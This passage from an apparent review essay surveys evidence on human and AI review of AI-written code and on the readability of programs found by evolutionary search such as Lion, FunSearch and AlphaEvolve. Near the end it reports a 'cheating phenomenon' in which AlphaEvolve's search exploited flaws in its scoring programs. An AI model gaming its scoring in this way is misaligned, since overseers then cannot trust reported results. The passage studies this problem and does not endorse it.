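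This fits the larger share of instructions in the data from Duma and colleagues. Reviewers seem to talk to agents more as if they were giving orders than discussing the code with a colleague. If so, review may do less to spread an understanding of the code, which is its second purpose. But reviewers may instead ask fewer questions because agents get simpler tasks or describe their changes at greater length. Neither study assigned the same tasks to people and agents, so neither can show that reviewers ask less because the author is a machine.

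### What reviewers say they need before approving

Comments on GitHub don't show how a reviewer decided that a change was safe. In two papers from October 2026, Rahman, Alam and colleagues asked practitioners about this directly. *Plausible Is Not Enough* covers trust and evidence, and *Who Pays the Review Cost?* covers workload and fairness. Both apparently use the same survey, since the sample of 239 people from 31 countries and the recruitment details match exactly. They shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other.

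About half of the respondents had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests. They answered matching questions about changes written by people and changes written mainly by AI:

| Respondents' answers | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Initial trust is high or very high | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Tests of the risky behaviour most often settle the matter | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Reasoning through all the critical cases oneself most often settles it | 28.5% | 55.2% |
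| Would block a change if one part remained uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would approve it and record the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Unclear ownership is a main reason to stop reviewing | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Overall, 64.9% of respondents trusted AI-written changes less, 10.9% trusted them more and the rest saw no difference. The effect was large, at −0.77 on a scale where −1 would mean that everyone who saw a difference trusted AI-written changes less, and 0 that the differences in each direction balanced out. It varied little with respondents' experience as developers or reviewers.

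Respondents chose about three methods for verifying difficult logic whether a person or an AI wrote the code, but the mix of methods differed. For AI-written code, more of them ran or inspected the tests (65.0% against 52.1%) or rewrote part of the logic themselves (20.5% against 11.1%). They also ranked running the code higher, and writing feedback lower, among the ways they spend review time.

That could help explain why reviewers leave fewer direct comments on agents' pull requests, since running a program on one's own computer leaves no trace on GitHub. But reviewers who check less would also leave fewer comments, and people may overstate how careful they are.

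The survey can't show that AI authorship causes the extra caution. The question about human-written code always came just before the one about AI-written code, on the same page, which encourages people to look for a contrast. Respondents may also have pictured quite different changes, such as a colleague's small fix and a stranger's sprawling one. Another question asked what makes AI-written changes harder to approve, which assumes that they are harder, and 158 of 225 people described them that way. Of those 158, 40.5% said the AI lacked knowledge of the project or its constraints, the most common reason.

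Reviewers were still less willing to accept AI-written changes than human-written ones after the changes had passed automatic checks. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* asked respondents how likely they would be to accept such changes without more explanation. The largest difference was for refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does: 52.3% said they would probably accept human-written refactoring, against 19.7% for AI-written. Tests can only partly confirm that the code's behavior hasn't changed, so reviewers have to rely on the author for the rest. For security code, few respondents would accept either human-written or AI-written changes without more explanation (8.4% and 5.4%).

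The wording makes these gaps somewhat too large, because the AI version asked specifically about additional human explanation. The difference between types of change still helps in deciding what to review. Even if an agent passes every test after tidying up its own scaffold, many reviewers would want someone to explain why the agent's behaviour hasn't changed.

Respondents chose which items submitted with a change would help most. About 13% chose a named maintenance owner, whether a person or an AI had written the code. But 33.9% chose the statement "I can explain and maintain this change" for AI-written code, compared with 16.3% for human-written code. A rule that requires human approval could require that statement as well as a signature, though the statement's value would still depend on the person's honesty and self-knowledge.

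People can misjudge how secure their code is. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which 47 people did security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more confident that it was secure. The participants were writing code, not reviewing it, but many people who submit AI-written changes are in a similar position.

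### What a label does to judgment

Experiments can separate the effect of knowing that AI wrote code from the effect of the code itself by showing reviewers the same code under different labels. Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) ran one with 385 participants in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*. Each participant reviewed a set of changes and decided whether to accept a proposed revision to the code. The researchers varied whether the code was simple or complex, whether the revision was labeled as written by a person or an AI, and whether it was correct.

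The label had no statistically supported effect on people's decisions, but participants accepted incorrect revisions significantly more often when the code was complex. The study doesn't prove that labels never matter, and accepting one suggested revision is a smaller decision than approving a whole pull request.

If people review only the risky changes, a change's complexity is one reason to send it to them, but they seem more likely to accept errors in complex code. Asking the author to split or simplify the change before review may help more than adding another reviewer.

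In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) did find signs of bias against AI. They showed 111 master's students and 14 professionals four real security flaws, each with one fix written by GPT-4o and one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both fixes passed the relevant tests. After participants chose a fix, the researchers falsely told some that a person had written the one they chose, and others that a person had written the one they rejected. Everyone could then choose again.

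Participants tended to switch to the fix they now believed a person had written, and some admitted the bias. Those who mentioned authorship in their explanations were more likely to switch, but most participants ignored authorship.

The two experiments differ in ways that could explain their results. Iannone and colleagues revealed the supposed author after people had decided and immediately invited them to reconsider, which draws attention to the label. Their participants also had two acceptable fixes to choose from, so switching was easy. Singh and colleagues asked people to decide whether a single revision was good enough.

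Earlier experiments were smaller. In a 2020 experiment by Huang and colleagues, summarised by Rahman and colleagues, 37 students accepted pull requests slightly less often when the requests were labelled as machine-written. The changes came from an older kind of repair program. In a 2024 experiment by Tang and colleagues, 28 students checked code more and repaired it better when they were told that a language model had written it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that the code fragments in that study were short and that the participants couldn't reliably recognise machine-written code without being told.

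Labeling code as machine-written may therefore be useful if it prompts reviewers to check more carefully, but harmful if it leads them to reject good code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that reviewers may stop noticing a label that appears on nearly every change. On a team like Claude Code's, where Claude writes most of the code, marking the parts that a person has checked might be more informative.

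None of these experiments measures what share of the faults in machine-written changes reviewers find, compared with equally difficult faults in human-written code. That detection rate is the `q` in the calculation of when a review is worth the time. To estimate it, researchers could plant known faults in both kinds of code, hide the authorship from reviewers, and count the faults they find.

### Fairness and effort

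Rahman and colleagues asked survey respondents how an author's visible effort affected their reviews. In 57.0% of the 128 usable answers, respondents said that reviewers put in more effort when the author has done so. In 45.3%, they said that reviewing code that showed little human work felt more like an audit, and in 43.0% they described frustration at having work passed on to them. One respondent objected to a change that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour".

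Most respondents didn't consider AI use itself unfair. In 60.9% of the answers, AI-written changes were acceptable if the submitter understood the code, had checked it and could answer questions. A smaller group (17.2%) wanted the same standards for all code, however it was produced.

The respondents also tried to keep contributing open to newcomers. If an unfamiliar contributor seemed to submit AI output and move on, 55.6% said they would ask for evidence of understanding before reviewing, while only 12.6% said they would close pull requests that looked like unmodified AI output. They judged whether such a contributor was serious far more by how the person responded to feedback than by an active GitHub profile.

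When an agent proposes a change to itself, there may be no person who submitted it. The reviewer then has no one's effort to reward, and no one learns from the feedback unless a person later reads it. This survey's respondents would probably want someone to take responsibility for the change before they spent time on it. This is a practical reason, besides accountability, to name an owner before review starts.

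### How much review a team can supply

Review capacity runs short as engineers use agents to open more pull requests. If every pull request needs one colleague to review it, each engineer has to review, on average, as many as they open. At fifteen minutes each, reviewing two a day takes half an hour, and reviewing the ten a day that some engineers now open with agents takes two and a half hours. Hiring more engineers doesn't reduce each engineer's review load if the new engineers use agents at the same rate.

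In a survey by Rahman and colleagues, 77.8% of respondents said the number of pull requests needing review had increased since AI-written ones became common in their projects, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. These are impressions, and other changes in the projects could have contributed to the increase.

Rahman and colleagues also cite a study of 294 open-source projects by Afroz and colleagues, who found growing pressure from contributions. They estimated that the share of one-time contributors' pull requests that projects merged was about 18% lower than it would have been without AI-generated contributions. If the model behind that estimate is right, the shortage of review also hurts people who want to join a project.

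Reviewers protect their time by setting conditions for reviewing AI-written changes. Two thirds of the respondents wait for a change to pass the automatic checks, and 56.9% want a clear description or purpose. About 65% put off or skip changes with vague, generic AI-written descriptions, and half do so for very large changes not split into clear parts. Only 19.2% said they apply the same entry criteria whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

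Splitting large changes makes each part easier to understand but creates more pull requests to approve. A team would avoid trading one problem for the other by limiting both the size of each change and the number of pull requests an agent may have open at once.

Dao and colleagues propose using a program to predict which pull requests will take the most effort, defined as the top fifth by number of reviews and comments. There is always a top fifth, so the existence of this group doesn't show that agents' changes take more work than people's. The program uses facts available when a pull request opens, such as its size and the types of file it changes. By flagging 20% of pull requests, it caught 69% of the high-effort ones.

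Most of that success comes from the size of the pull request. On later pull requests in the dataset, the program had a 96% chance of ranking a randomly chosen demanding one above an ordinary one, and ranking by size alone had a 93% chance. In projects the program hadn't seen before, the figures fell to 83% and 65%. A team that wanted to use the program would therefore need to test it on its own code first.

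Dao and colleagues suggest quickly rejecting complex changes that come without a plan, because they think agents often fail when a reviewer asks for revisions. Their figures give limited support for that belief. They counted a pull request as abandoned if the project rejected it and the agent made no new changes for more than 14 days after a person's feedback. The abandonment rate was 3.8% overall and 10.0% for Codex, and they give no rate for human authors.

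The forecast could still help a team plan its day, since a maintainer with a free hour might choose one difficult change or several easy ones. But it would be a poor way to decide which changes can skip human approval, because a one-line edit to a refund rule might attract no comments and still give thousands of customers the wrong refund.

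## Whether an AI reviewer can replace a human one

A team that can't provide enough human review can have a language model read every change instead. Two figures from Anthropic suggest this is worthwhile. Anthropic estimates that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. When it launched its AI reviewer in March 2026, Anthropic reported that the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments had risen from 16% to 54%.

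Anthropic made both measurements itself, using its own tool, and they count different things. The first counts bugs that later caused incidents and that the AI reviewer would have caught beforehand. Anthropic's engineers had missed all of the bugs in this sample, so human reviewers would score zero on it by construction. The result suggests that AI review adds something to human review, but it can't show that AI could replace human review, because the sample excludes bugs that people caught before they could cause incidents. Anthropic also doesn't report the number of false alarms, and a finding prevents an incident only if an engineer believes it.

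In the second measurement, a hit is any pull request that got a substantive comment, whether or not the code had a bug. Engineers marked less than 1% of the AI reviewer's findings as incorrect, but they may not have bothered to mark bad comments they ignored. The reviewer found something in 84% of changes over 1,000 lines and 31% of those under 50. It flagged one routine-looking, one-line change that would have broken authentication for a production service. The engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught it.

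### Bugs that people missed and bugs that people found

Outside researchers mostly report recall, the share of known faults that a reviewer finds, and precision, the share of its comments that point to a real fault. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) measured recall on 174 old pull requests from open-source Python projects, each of which had introduced a bug that somebody later reported. The best of nine systems found about 33% of the bugs, which is close to Anthropic's figure. Both samples consist of bugs that people had missed. The models were fairly old when the study came out, so newer ones may do better.

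*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) instead used problems that human reviewers had raised. The AI reviewers, including Claude Code and Codex, found only about 40% of them. Each sample is unfair to one side, but together they show that people and AI reviewers notice different things. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites a more direct comparison, a 2024 study by McAleese and colleagues in which models trained to criticise code caught more bugs than unaided people. The models also invented bugs, but people working with a model invented fewer than the model alone.

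The usefulness of a reviewer's comments is a poor measure of what share of the bugs it finds. Pereira and colleagues rated 78.0% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist as useful, but the tool found 8.1% of the known bugs. Anthropic's rise from 16% to 54% is a weak measure for the same reason.

AI reviewers that find more problems also tend to raise more false alarms. In tests reported in *OpenCodeReview* (2026), Claude Code running on two of the models found 23% to 29% of the listed problems, but only 7% to 8% of its comments matched one. Codex found 5% of the problems, and 28% of its comments matched. The paper's own tool had the best combined score on these two measures, finding 12% to 20% of the problems with 25% to 38% of its comments matching. A correct comment about a problem missing from the list counts as a false alarm, so the share of comments that are correct is probably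 higher than reported for all three tools.

### Changes that pass the tests and are still wrong

A reviewer is most useful for catching faulty changes that pass the automatic checks. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude models as reviewers of 90 agent-written fixes for Django, a web framework. All 90 had passed the SWE-bench tests, but stricter tests and a manual check marked 55 as wrong. The reviewers could read the whole codebase and run their own tests. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of the three, accepted 25 of the 55 wrong fixes (45%) at its high effort setting and rejected two of the 35 correct ones. Every other combination of model and effort accepted more of the wrong fixes, up to 78%.

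Shen and colleagues estimate that about one in six Django fixes that pass the original tests is wrong. At that rate, 100 out of 600 would be wrong, and Opus would reject about 55 of those along with 29 correct ones. This would lower the share of wrong fixes among those accepted from 17% to 9%, but about a third of the rejections would be mistaken.

The true miss rate may be lower than 45%. For 32 of the 55 wrong fixes, the original bug report may not require what the stricter test checks, so accepting some of them may have been reasonable. A language model classified those 32 fixes, and Shen and colleagues want a person to redo the classification.

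AI reviewers do better on short programs. In one experiment in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a coding agent accepted none of 157 buggy programs, but it rejected 26 of 143 correct ones (18%). In 168 of its 300 reviews, it replaced the program with its own version before running anything, so it never tested the original.

Pereira and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should assist people and shouldn't gate merges. But the evidence is much worse for letting a clean AI review replace a person's approval than for letting an AI reviewer's open findings block a merge. When findings block merges, precision matters most, because a false finding takes up some of the author's time. A reviewer that replaces human approval needs high recall above all, and one that misses about half of the wrong changes is a weak substitute.

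A human review saves less time if an AI has already reviewed the code. In the earlier billing example, a 15-minute human review saved 30 minutes on average. If an AI reviewer had already removed a third of the faults at random, the human review would save 20 minutes, which is still more than the 15 it takes. The AI would have to remove more than half of the faults before the human review took longer than the time it saved, or somewhat fewer if it mainly removed faults that people also find.

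### Which comments developers act on

OpenAI tuned its reviewer to make fewer comments and be right more often, because engineers stop using a noisy tool. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give the reasoning as a formula. In effect, a comment is worth posting if

`P(correct) × cost saved > cost of checking it + P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm`

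A comment about a very damaging bug can be worth posting even if it is probably wrong, while a correct comment about a typo may not be. OpenAI's engineers changed their code after 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. The rate was 46% for comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex and 53% for comments on human-written ones.

Adoption was much lower in the open-source projects that Zhong and colleagues studied. The projects adopted 16.6% of the code edits that AI reviewers proposed and 56.5% of those that people proposed. These rates aren't comparable with OpenAI's, because Zhong and colleagues counted only specific replacement code that ended up in the merged version.

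The totals are more favourable to the AI reviewers. They proposed 88,011 edits and people proposed 25,673, and authors adopted about 14,500 from each. But authors also had to handle some 73,000 AI suggestions that they didn't use. The adopted AI edits increased the size and complexity of the code more than the adopted human edits did.

*AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that an author can apply an edit or close a discussion without fixing the problem that prompted it. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) covers 1.02 million pull requests from 207 projects. Reviews involving agents were often associated with faster decisions, but not with better review quality.

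Fixing code can also go wrong when agents do all the work. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes a test in which one agent wrote code, another reviewed it and a third addressed the comments. The reviewer raised real problems, but the average score didn't change significantly.

### Five reviewers with one blind spot

The main objection to AI review is that the reviewer is often the same model as the author. Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations in which an agent reviewed an agent's code, and in 872 of them the agent was reviewing its own code. If a model writes a bug because it has no information about a rule, it will probably miss the bug when it reviews the code. Adding more copies of the model doesn't help with such bugs.

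Suppose five reviewers each miss 20% of bugs. If their misses are independent, the chance that all five miss a particular bug is

`0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032`

or 0.032%, about one bug in 3,000. Now suppose that 15% of all bugs are of a kind that this model never notices. Each reviewer still misses 20% overall if it also misses about 6% of the other bugs. The five together catch practically all of those others, but they miss everything in the blind spot, so they miss about 15% of all bugs. That is nearly 500 times as many as before, and a sixth copy would change nothing. A different model that caught four fifths of the bugs in the blind spot would bring the figure down to 3%.

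A team can't tell these two cases apart by measuring one reviewer's miss rate, which is 20% in both. The team has to check whether repeated reviews miss the same bugs. Shen and colleagues had Opus review 20 of the Django fixes a second time, and it gave the same verdict on every one. With only 20 repeats, the true rate of changed verdicts could still be as high as 16%, but the result gives little reason to expect a vote among copies to help much.

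A model can find faults in its own work. *Broken by Default* (2026) took 89 pieces of code with proven security flaws and asked the model that had written each one to review it for vulnerabilities. The models recognised 70 of them (79%), so in most cases they had the relevant knowledge but hadn't used it when writing the code. Because all 89 pieces were vulnerable, the test can't show how often the models would raise false alarms about safe code.

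### Adding a different model

paddo had other companies' models, including Codex and Google's Gemini, review changes that Claude had already reviewed. The log from 20 September to 27 October 2026 contains 51 such reviews. In 45 of them, the second model found at least one bug that Claude then confirmed, and in 29 it found a serious one, such as a refund that the program counted twice after a payment timeout. About one in four of the second models' findings was wrong.

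paddo calls these numbers a signal and not a benchmark. Claude had reviewed at medium effort, and some of the code changed between the two reviews, so some of the bugs were new. A small model extracted the counts from the reports, and paddo only spot-checked them. One large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews, and all the serious bugs came from about ten changes.

The log also has no baseline, since a second Claude review might have found many of the same bugs. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) warns that its own comparison of two model families can't separate differences between models from differences between runs unless the same family also reviews twice.

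*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared two reviews by the same model with reviews by two different models. They reviewed 30 code modules, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude, with 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%.

The gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from mixing models. On the material where Song could compare them, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52% of the errors and the mixed pair found 57%, a difference that could be due to chance. The scoring may also have favoured GPT-5.4, because a program matched findings to errors partly by Korean keywords, and 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first of the two runs were in English.

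Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tried every pairing of two models on 116 programming problems. The table gives the share of programs that passed hidden tests at the end:

| Who wrote the draft | No review | Claude reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Review by a different model doesn't always help. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed three that failed and broke 13 that worked. It did much better with its own drafts, even though it presumably had the same blind spots when reviewing as when writing. On these problems, the reviewer's strength relative to the author seems to have mattered more than whether they were different models.

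Bad reviews were unusually harmful in this set-up because the reviewer had to return a finished program without running anything, so it could throw away a working draft. If it had only commented, someone could have checked the comments before changing the code, as Claude did in paddo's process. A team that adds a second model should probably choose one about as strong as the one that wrote the code, and still check its comments before acting on them.

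### Knowing what the code is for

A second model doesn't help if both models lack information about what the code is supposed to do. Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, planted bugs that broke specialist rules but looked like normal code, and had four AI reviewers examine each function five times. One function swapped the minimum fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini caught the error every time, while Claude missed it every time and asserted that the swapped figures were the official rule. All four reviewers missed a violation of a medical coding rule in all 20 attempts. The study used a few bugs chosen to be hard, so it doesn't show how common such misses are.

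One solution is to give the AI reviewer the rules in writing. In an early version of one experiment, comments in the code accidentally stated the rules, and Zietsman had to remove them because Claude could check the code against them. With Anthropic's reviewer, a company can put its own rules in a file that every reviewing agent reads. Anthropic's example is a rule that every database query must be limited to the data of the customer who made the request. A human reviewer may not know the medical coding rule either.

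Human reviewers are more likely than AI reviewers to ask when something is unclear. In the data from Zhong and colleagues, about 43% of human reviewers' comments on human-written code included a question, compared with about 4% of AI reviewers' comments. Developers could build AI reviewers that ask more questions, but someone would still have to know the answers.

Even an accurate AI reviewer doesn't leave a team with engineers who understand the system. About 85% of conversations started by AI reviewers end after the first comment, so they seldom lead to a discussion that people might learn from. Engineers can ask a model to explain the code when they need to. This helps, but during an outage they have to know enough to notice when an explanation is wrong. Laycock's alternative, pair programming, avoids this problem if the team sets aside time for it.

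An AI reviewer also can't be answerable for a change. Anthropic tells companies to ensure that every part of their code has a human owner, to cancel approvals if the code changes afterwards, and to keep the owners' credentials away from agents. Supporters of AI review can accept this and still say that the owner needn't read the code, since managers answer for plenty of work they haven't checked line by line. That is reasonable if the owner can decide which checks run, can stop a release, and knows roughly what the AI reviewer misses in that codebase. The owner can find this out by running the reviewer on old changes that turned out to contain bugs.

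## Whether code produced by automated search can be understood

Search-based code generation, the method behind Janus Manager and the Darwin Gödel Machine, builds on whichever variants score well, so reviewers can't assume, as they usually do, that whoever wrote a line of code had a reason for it. A line can survive the search because it improves the score, because it was in the same variant as another line that does, or because it didn't lower the score.

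### From random edits to language models

Genetic programming, the older form of this search, treats a program as a tree. In the tree for `price * 2 + tax`, the plus sign is at the top, with the multiplication on one branch and `tax` on the other. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) describes the three basic operations. Mutation adds or changes parts of a tree at random, crossover swaps parts between two trees, and selection picks the programs that go on to the next round. For example, mutation might change the 2 to 2.3, and the new value stays if the program's score rises.

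Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, used a simple form of automated search to look for a better optimizer, the rule that adjusts a neural network's weights during training. They kept a pool of 1,000 programs. At each step the search picked two at random, copied the better one, made a random edit to the copy and dropped the oldest program from the pool. One run produced 200,000 to 300,000 programs.

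*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, which uses a language model instead of random edits to write new programs. FunSearch gives the model two earlier programs, the better one last, and the model writes a third. It changes one function of up to 20 lines and needs about a million attempts. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes FunSearch's successor, which can change files of several hundred lines and needs only thousands of attempts. Language models learned from code that people wrote, so their programs tend to look more like human code than randomly edited programs do. The score used to select programs still measures only their results, unless somebody adds a measure of clarity.

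### One program before and after cleaning

Chen and colleagues used automated search to find Lion, an optimizer that Google has used in its search advertising. The raw code was much longer than the published version. By the end of a run, about 70% of the statements in a program had no effect on its output, a build-up researchers call bloat. Chen and colleagues allowed bloat during the search because each edit affected only one statement, so a bigger improvement might need several useless statements to appear first.

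Software can remove this kind of bloat without running the program. *AutoML-Zero* (2020) prints evolved code beside a cleaned copy, which lacks, for example, a line that filled a variable with random numbers. For Lion, the same kind of cleaning left twelve statements and a return line. Three of the twelve were:

```
m2 = m * m
abs_m = sqrt(m2)
update = m / abs_m
```

Squaring a number and taking the root removes any minus sign, so the last line divides `m` by its own size. The answer is 1 when `m` is positive and −1 when it is negative. One line does the same:

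```
update = sign(m)
```

Some of the other simplifications were safer than others. One statement calculated a hyperbolic cosine that the next training step overwrote before anything used it, so deleting it changed nothing. Two more statements did affect the output: one limited the size of the gradient (the direction in which to adjust each weight), and the other took its arcsine. Chen and colleagues deleted both because they saw no drop in quality.

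The constants are harder to account for. The program kept a running average `v` of past gradients `g`, and updated it in two steps:

```
m = 0.101 * g + 0.899 * v
v = -0.109 * g + 1.109 * m
```

Substituting the first line into the second gives a new average of 0.003 times the latest gradient plus 0.997 times the old average. Chen and colleagues rounded the search's constants to 0.9 and 1.1, which changes those weights to 0.01 and 0.99. The published Lion thus gives the latest gradient about three times the weight it had in the program the search found. The rounding doesn't undermine their results, because they tested the cleaned version, but it shows that such a constant can have little reason behind its exact value. The search arrived at 1.109 by randomly multiplying and replacing constants, and kept it because of the score.

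### How much the programs grow

Programs can also grow when a language model makes the edits. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 121 runs of 100 rounds each, across four search systems. In the 59 runs on mathematical problems, the best program typically had 1.33 times as many lines and 1.70 times as many numeric constants as the starting program. In the 62 runs on programming-contest problems, which began with much longer programs, neither number changed much.

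That is mild compared with Lion's search, where useless statements made programs about three times as long as necessary. These runs were also far shorter, so they are weak evidence of what a search would do over months.

van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues (2025), in *Code Evolution Graphs*, studied older models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, and found that code generally got longer as the search went on. More complex code tended to score better on two of their three tasks and worse on the third, which was planning short routes between cities. The two positive results are hard to interpret. Later programs in a search are usually both longer and better, so length and score would rise together even if the extra code did nothing. The negative result can't come about that way, which makes it the more informative one.

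In a typical run by Pelleriti and colleagues, about 30% of the lines of code added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, usually about five rounds before. The most common edit was changing a number, but changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise the score.

To find out how much of the search's progress came just from tuning, researchers took programs from the middle of a run and let an ordinary optimisation routine adjust the constants, with 24 test runs for each program. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program did at least as well as the best program from the whole run. To get clearer code, a team could stop the search once the structure stops improving, then tune the constants separately. It could record the range and test data for each constant so that a reviewer would know where every number came from.

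An evolved program may also have a shorter history than the number of search rounds suggests. On the mathematical problems, the final program was typically only six edits away from the starting one, because most of the hundred rounds contributed nothing to it. A reviewer can reasonably read six diffs, unless some of them are complete rewrites.

A team that can't understand a program could also run the search step again. When Pelleriti and colleagues repeated the prompts that had produced 36 new best programs, they almost never got the same code, but the replacements typically reached 76% of the original score. Some of the replacements may be easier to read, although a quarter of the score is a lot to give up for readability.

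### What people learned from FunSearch

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2, with no three on a line, where lines may wrap around the edges. The goal is to find the largest one possible. In eight dimensions, the largest known cap set had 496 points until FunSearch found one with 512, in four of 140 attempts.

The program that built the 512-point set gives every point a priority, which it multiplies by 1.5 or 0.5 when certain pairs of coordinates match. Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed the matching pairs, named them reflections, and wrote out the set by hand as four groups of 128 points, without using priorities or multipliers.

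A second program built a set in 12 dimensions that mathematicians can use to make larger cap sets. Its code handled the 12 coordinates as four groups of three, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues checked and found that the set stayed the same when they rotated the coordinates within any group. They then searched only for sets with this kind of symmetry, a much smaller search. This raised a lower bound on how fast cap sets grow from 2.2180 to 2.2202, the largest improvement in 20 years.

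The same program contains the expression `0.98 ** (30 - (i % 4))`, where `**` means "to the power of". Its value is always between 0.545 and 0.580, and no one has given a reason for the 30. The mathematicians could ignore such details because they wanted an idea and could check the resulting set directly. A reviewer of code that is going into service can't ignore as much. Romera-Paredes and colleagues also use a weak standard when they call these programs interpretable, since they compare them with lists of numbers, and one of their sets has 237,984 members.

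FunSearch also produced a practical rule for packing items into bins as they arrive. For an item of size `s` and a bin with room `b` left, one version scores the bins like this and picks the highest:

```
most bins:        1000 - b * (b - s)
the tightest bin: s * (1000 - b * (b - s)) - (b - s)**4
```

Romera-Paredes and colleagues explain that the rule uses the tightest bin only if the item nearly fills it, which avoids leaving small gaps that nothing will fit. If an item of size 40 arrives when one bin has 45 units of space left and another has 100, the rule scores them 30,375 and −5,000, so the item goes into the first bin. If the first bin has 55 units left instead, its score falls to −43,625 and the item goes into the other bin.

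This explanation is correct, but only if sizes stay in their original units. Suppose a programmer later records every size as a fraction of a bin's capacity of 150. The tight bin from the first case now scores about 267 and the roomy one nearly 1,000, so the rule avoids the tightest bin even when the item fits it almost perfectly. The program would still run, and the comments that Romera-Paredes and colleagues added by hand would still seem right. A reviewer could find this problem by working through one example, without knowing bin-packing theory.

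### A scheduling rule at Google

AlphaEvolve's clearest program decides which machine in Google's data centres should run a job. Let `c` be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and `m` the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

`−(c + m + m/c + c/m)`

and the scheduler prefers the highest score, among other considerations. The last two terms add up to 2 when the shares are equal and to more when they differ. For a job that needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes, a machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free scores −3. One with 4 processors and 64 gigabytes free scores −4.875, because the job would use up its processors much faster than its memory. The rule thus helps to prevent stranded capacity, where a machine has memory to spare but no processors left to use it.

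An engineer can also see from the formula that the first two terms favour emptier machines, though it is less obvious why that helps. The last term would divide by zero for a job that asked for no memory, so someone should check whether such jobs exist. A bad score does limited damage because the rule only ranks machines that the scheduler has already found able to run the job.

According to Novikov and colleagues, the rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average, and measurements after it went live matched the simulations. They chose it over a neural network trained for the same task because it performed better and because engineers could understand, debug and predict it. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that the rule had been in use for more than a year. Since the rule was both easier to understand and better at the task, the case doesn't show what a company would do if the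 clearer program performed worse.

AlphaEvolve doesn't always write such short code. For matrix multiplication, it improved a program that searches for faster methods, making 15 edits that raised the number of adjustable settings from two to 13. The new version adds random noise in three places, sometimes replaces values at random, and limits large values by a threshold that rises and falls in cycles. Most of the additions have comments giving their purpose, such as "exploration", but the comments aren't evidence that the additions help. The stakes were low, since anyone can check a multiplication method exactly and then discard the program that found it.

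### When mathematicians could read the programs

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. They used it in two ways, and how well they could understand its programs depended largely on which one they chose.

In search mode, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for one good object, such as a dense packing of 11 shapes. Each program gets a fixed time, for example 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far. Early programs make big, rough improvements and later ones make small, specialised adjustments, so the final object may come from a chain of programs. Georgiev and colleagues say that these programs are hard to interpret, although people can still study the object.

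In AlphaEvolve's generalizer mode, one program has to solve the problem for every size and is scored on its average performance across many sizes. A trick that works for only one size adds little to the score, so the search favours programs that use a general pattern. For one problem about sets that contain a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve found such a pattern. A second AI system proved it correct, and a third turned that proof into one a computer could check.

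Georgiev and colleagues got more general and interpretable programs when they showed AlphaEvolve less data, giving it earlier solutions only for small problem sizes. Reading a program was also useful when it was hard to follow. For one problem, AlphaEvolve built complicated surfaces that a second AI system struggled to analyse, but the mathematicians simplified the idea by hand and got a better construction than AlphaEvolve's.

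They also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited faults in the scoring. Some of these faults came from checking a condition only at separate points when it should hold everywhere. If a function must never be negative and the scoring program tests it at a thousand points, a search can find a function that dips below zero between them. In other cases the scoring relied on answers from a cheap, unreliable language model. The evolved program may still be readable in such cases, because the fault is in the scoring program.

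Writing a good scoring program can take much longer than writing its first version. Georgiev and colleagues say preparing a problem usually took up to a few hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the hidden constraints that steered AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. The months probably include repeated runs and revisions, so both accounts can be right.

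### Making the search prefer simpler code

Designers can make a search favour short or clear programs, which is known as simplicity pressure. The most direct way is to subtract a penalty for length:

`score − penalty per line × number of lines`

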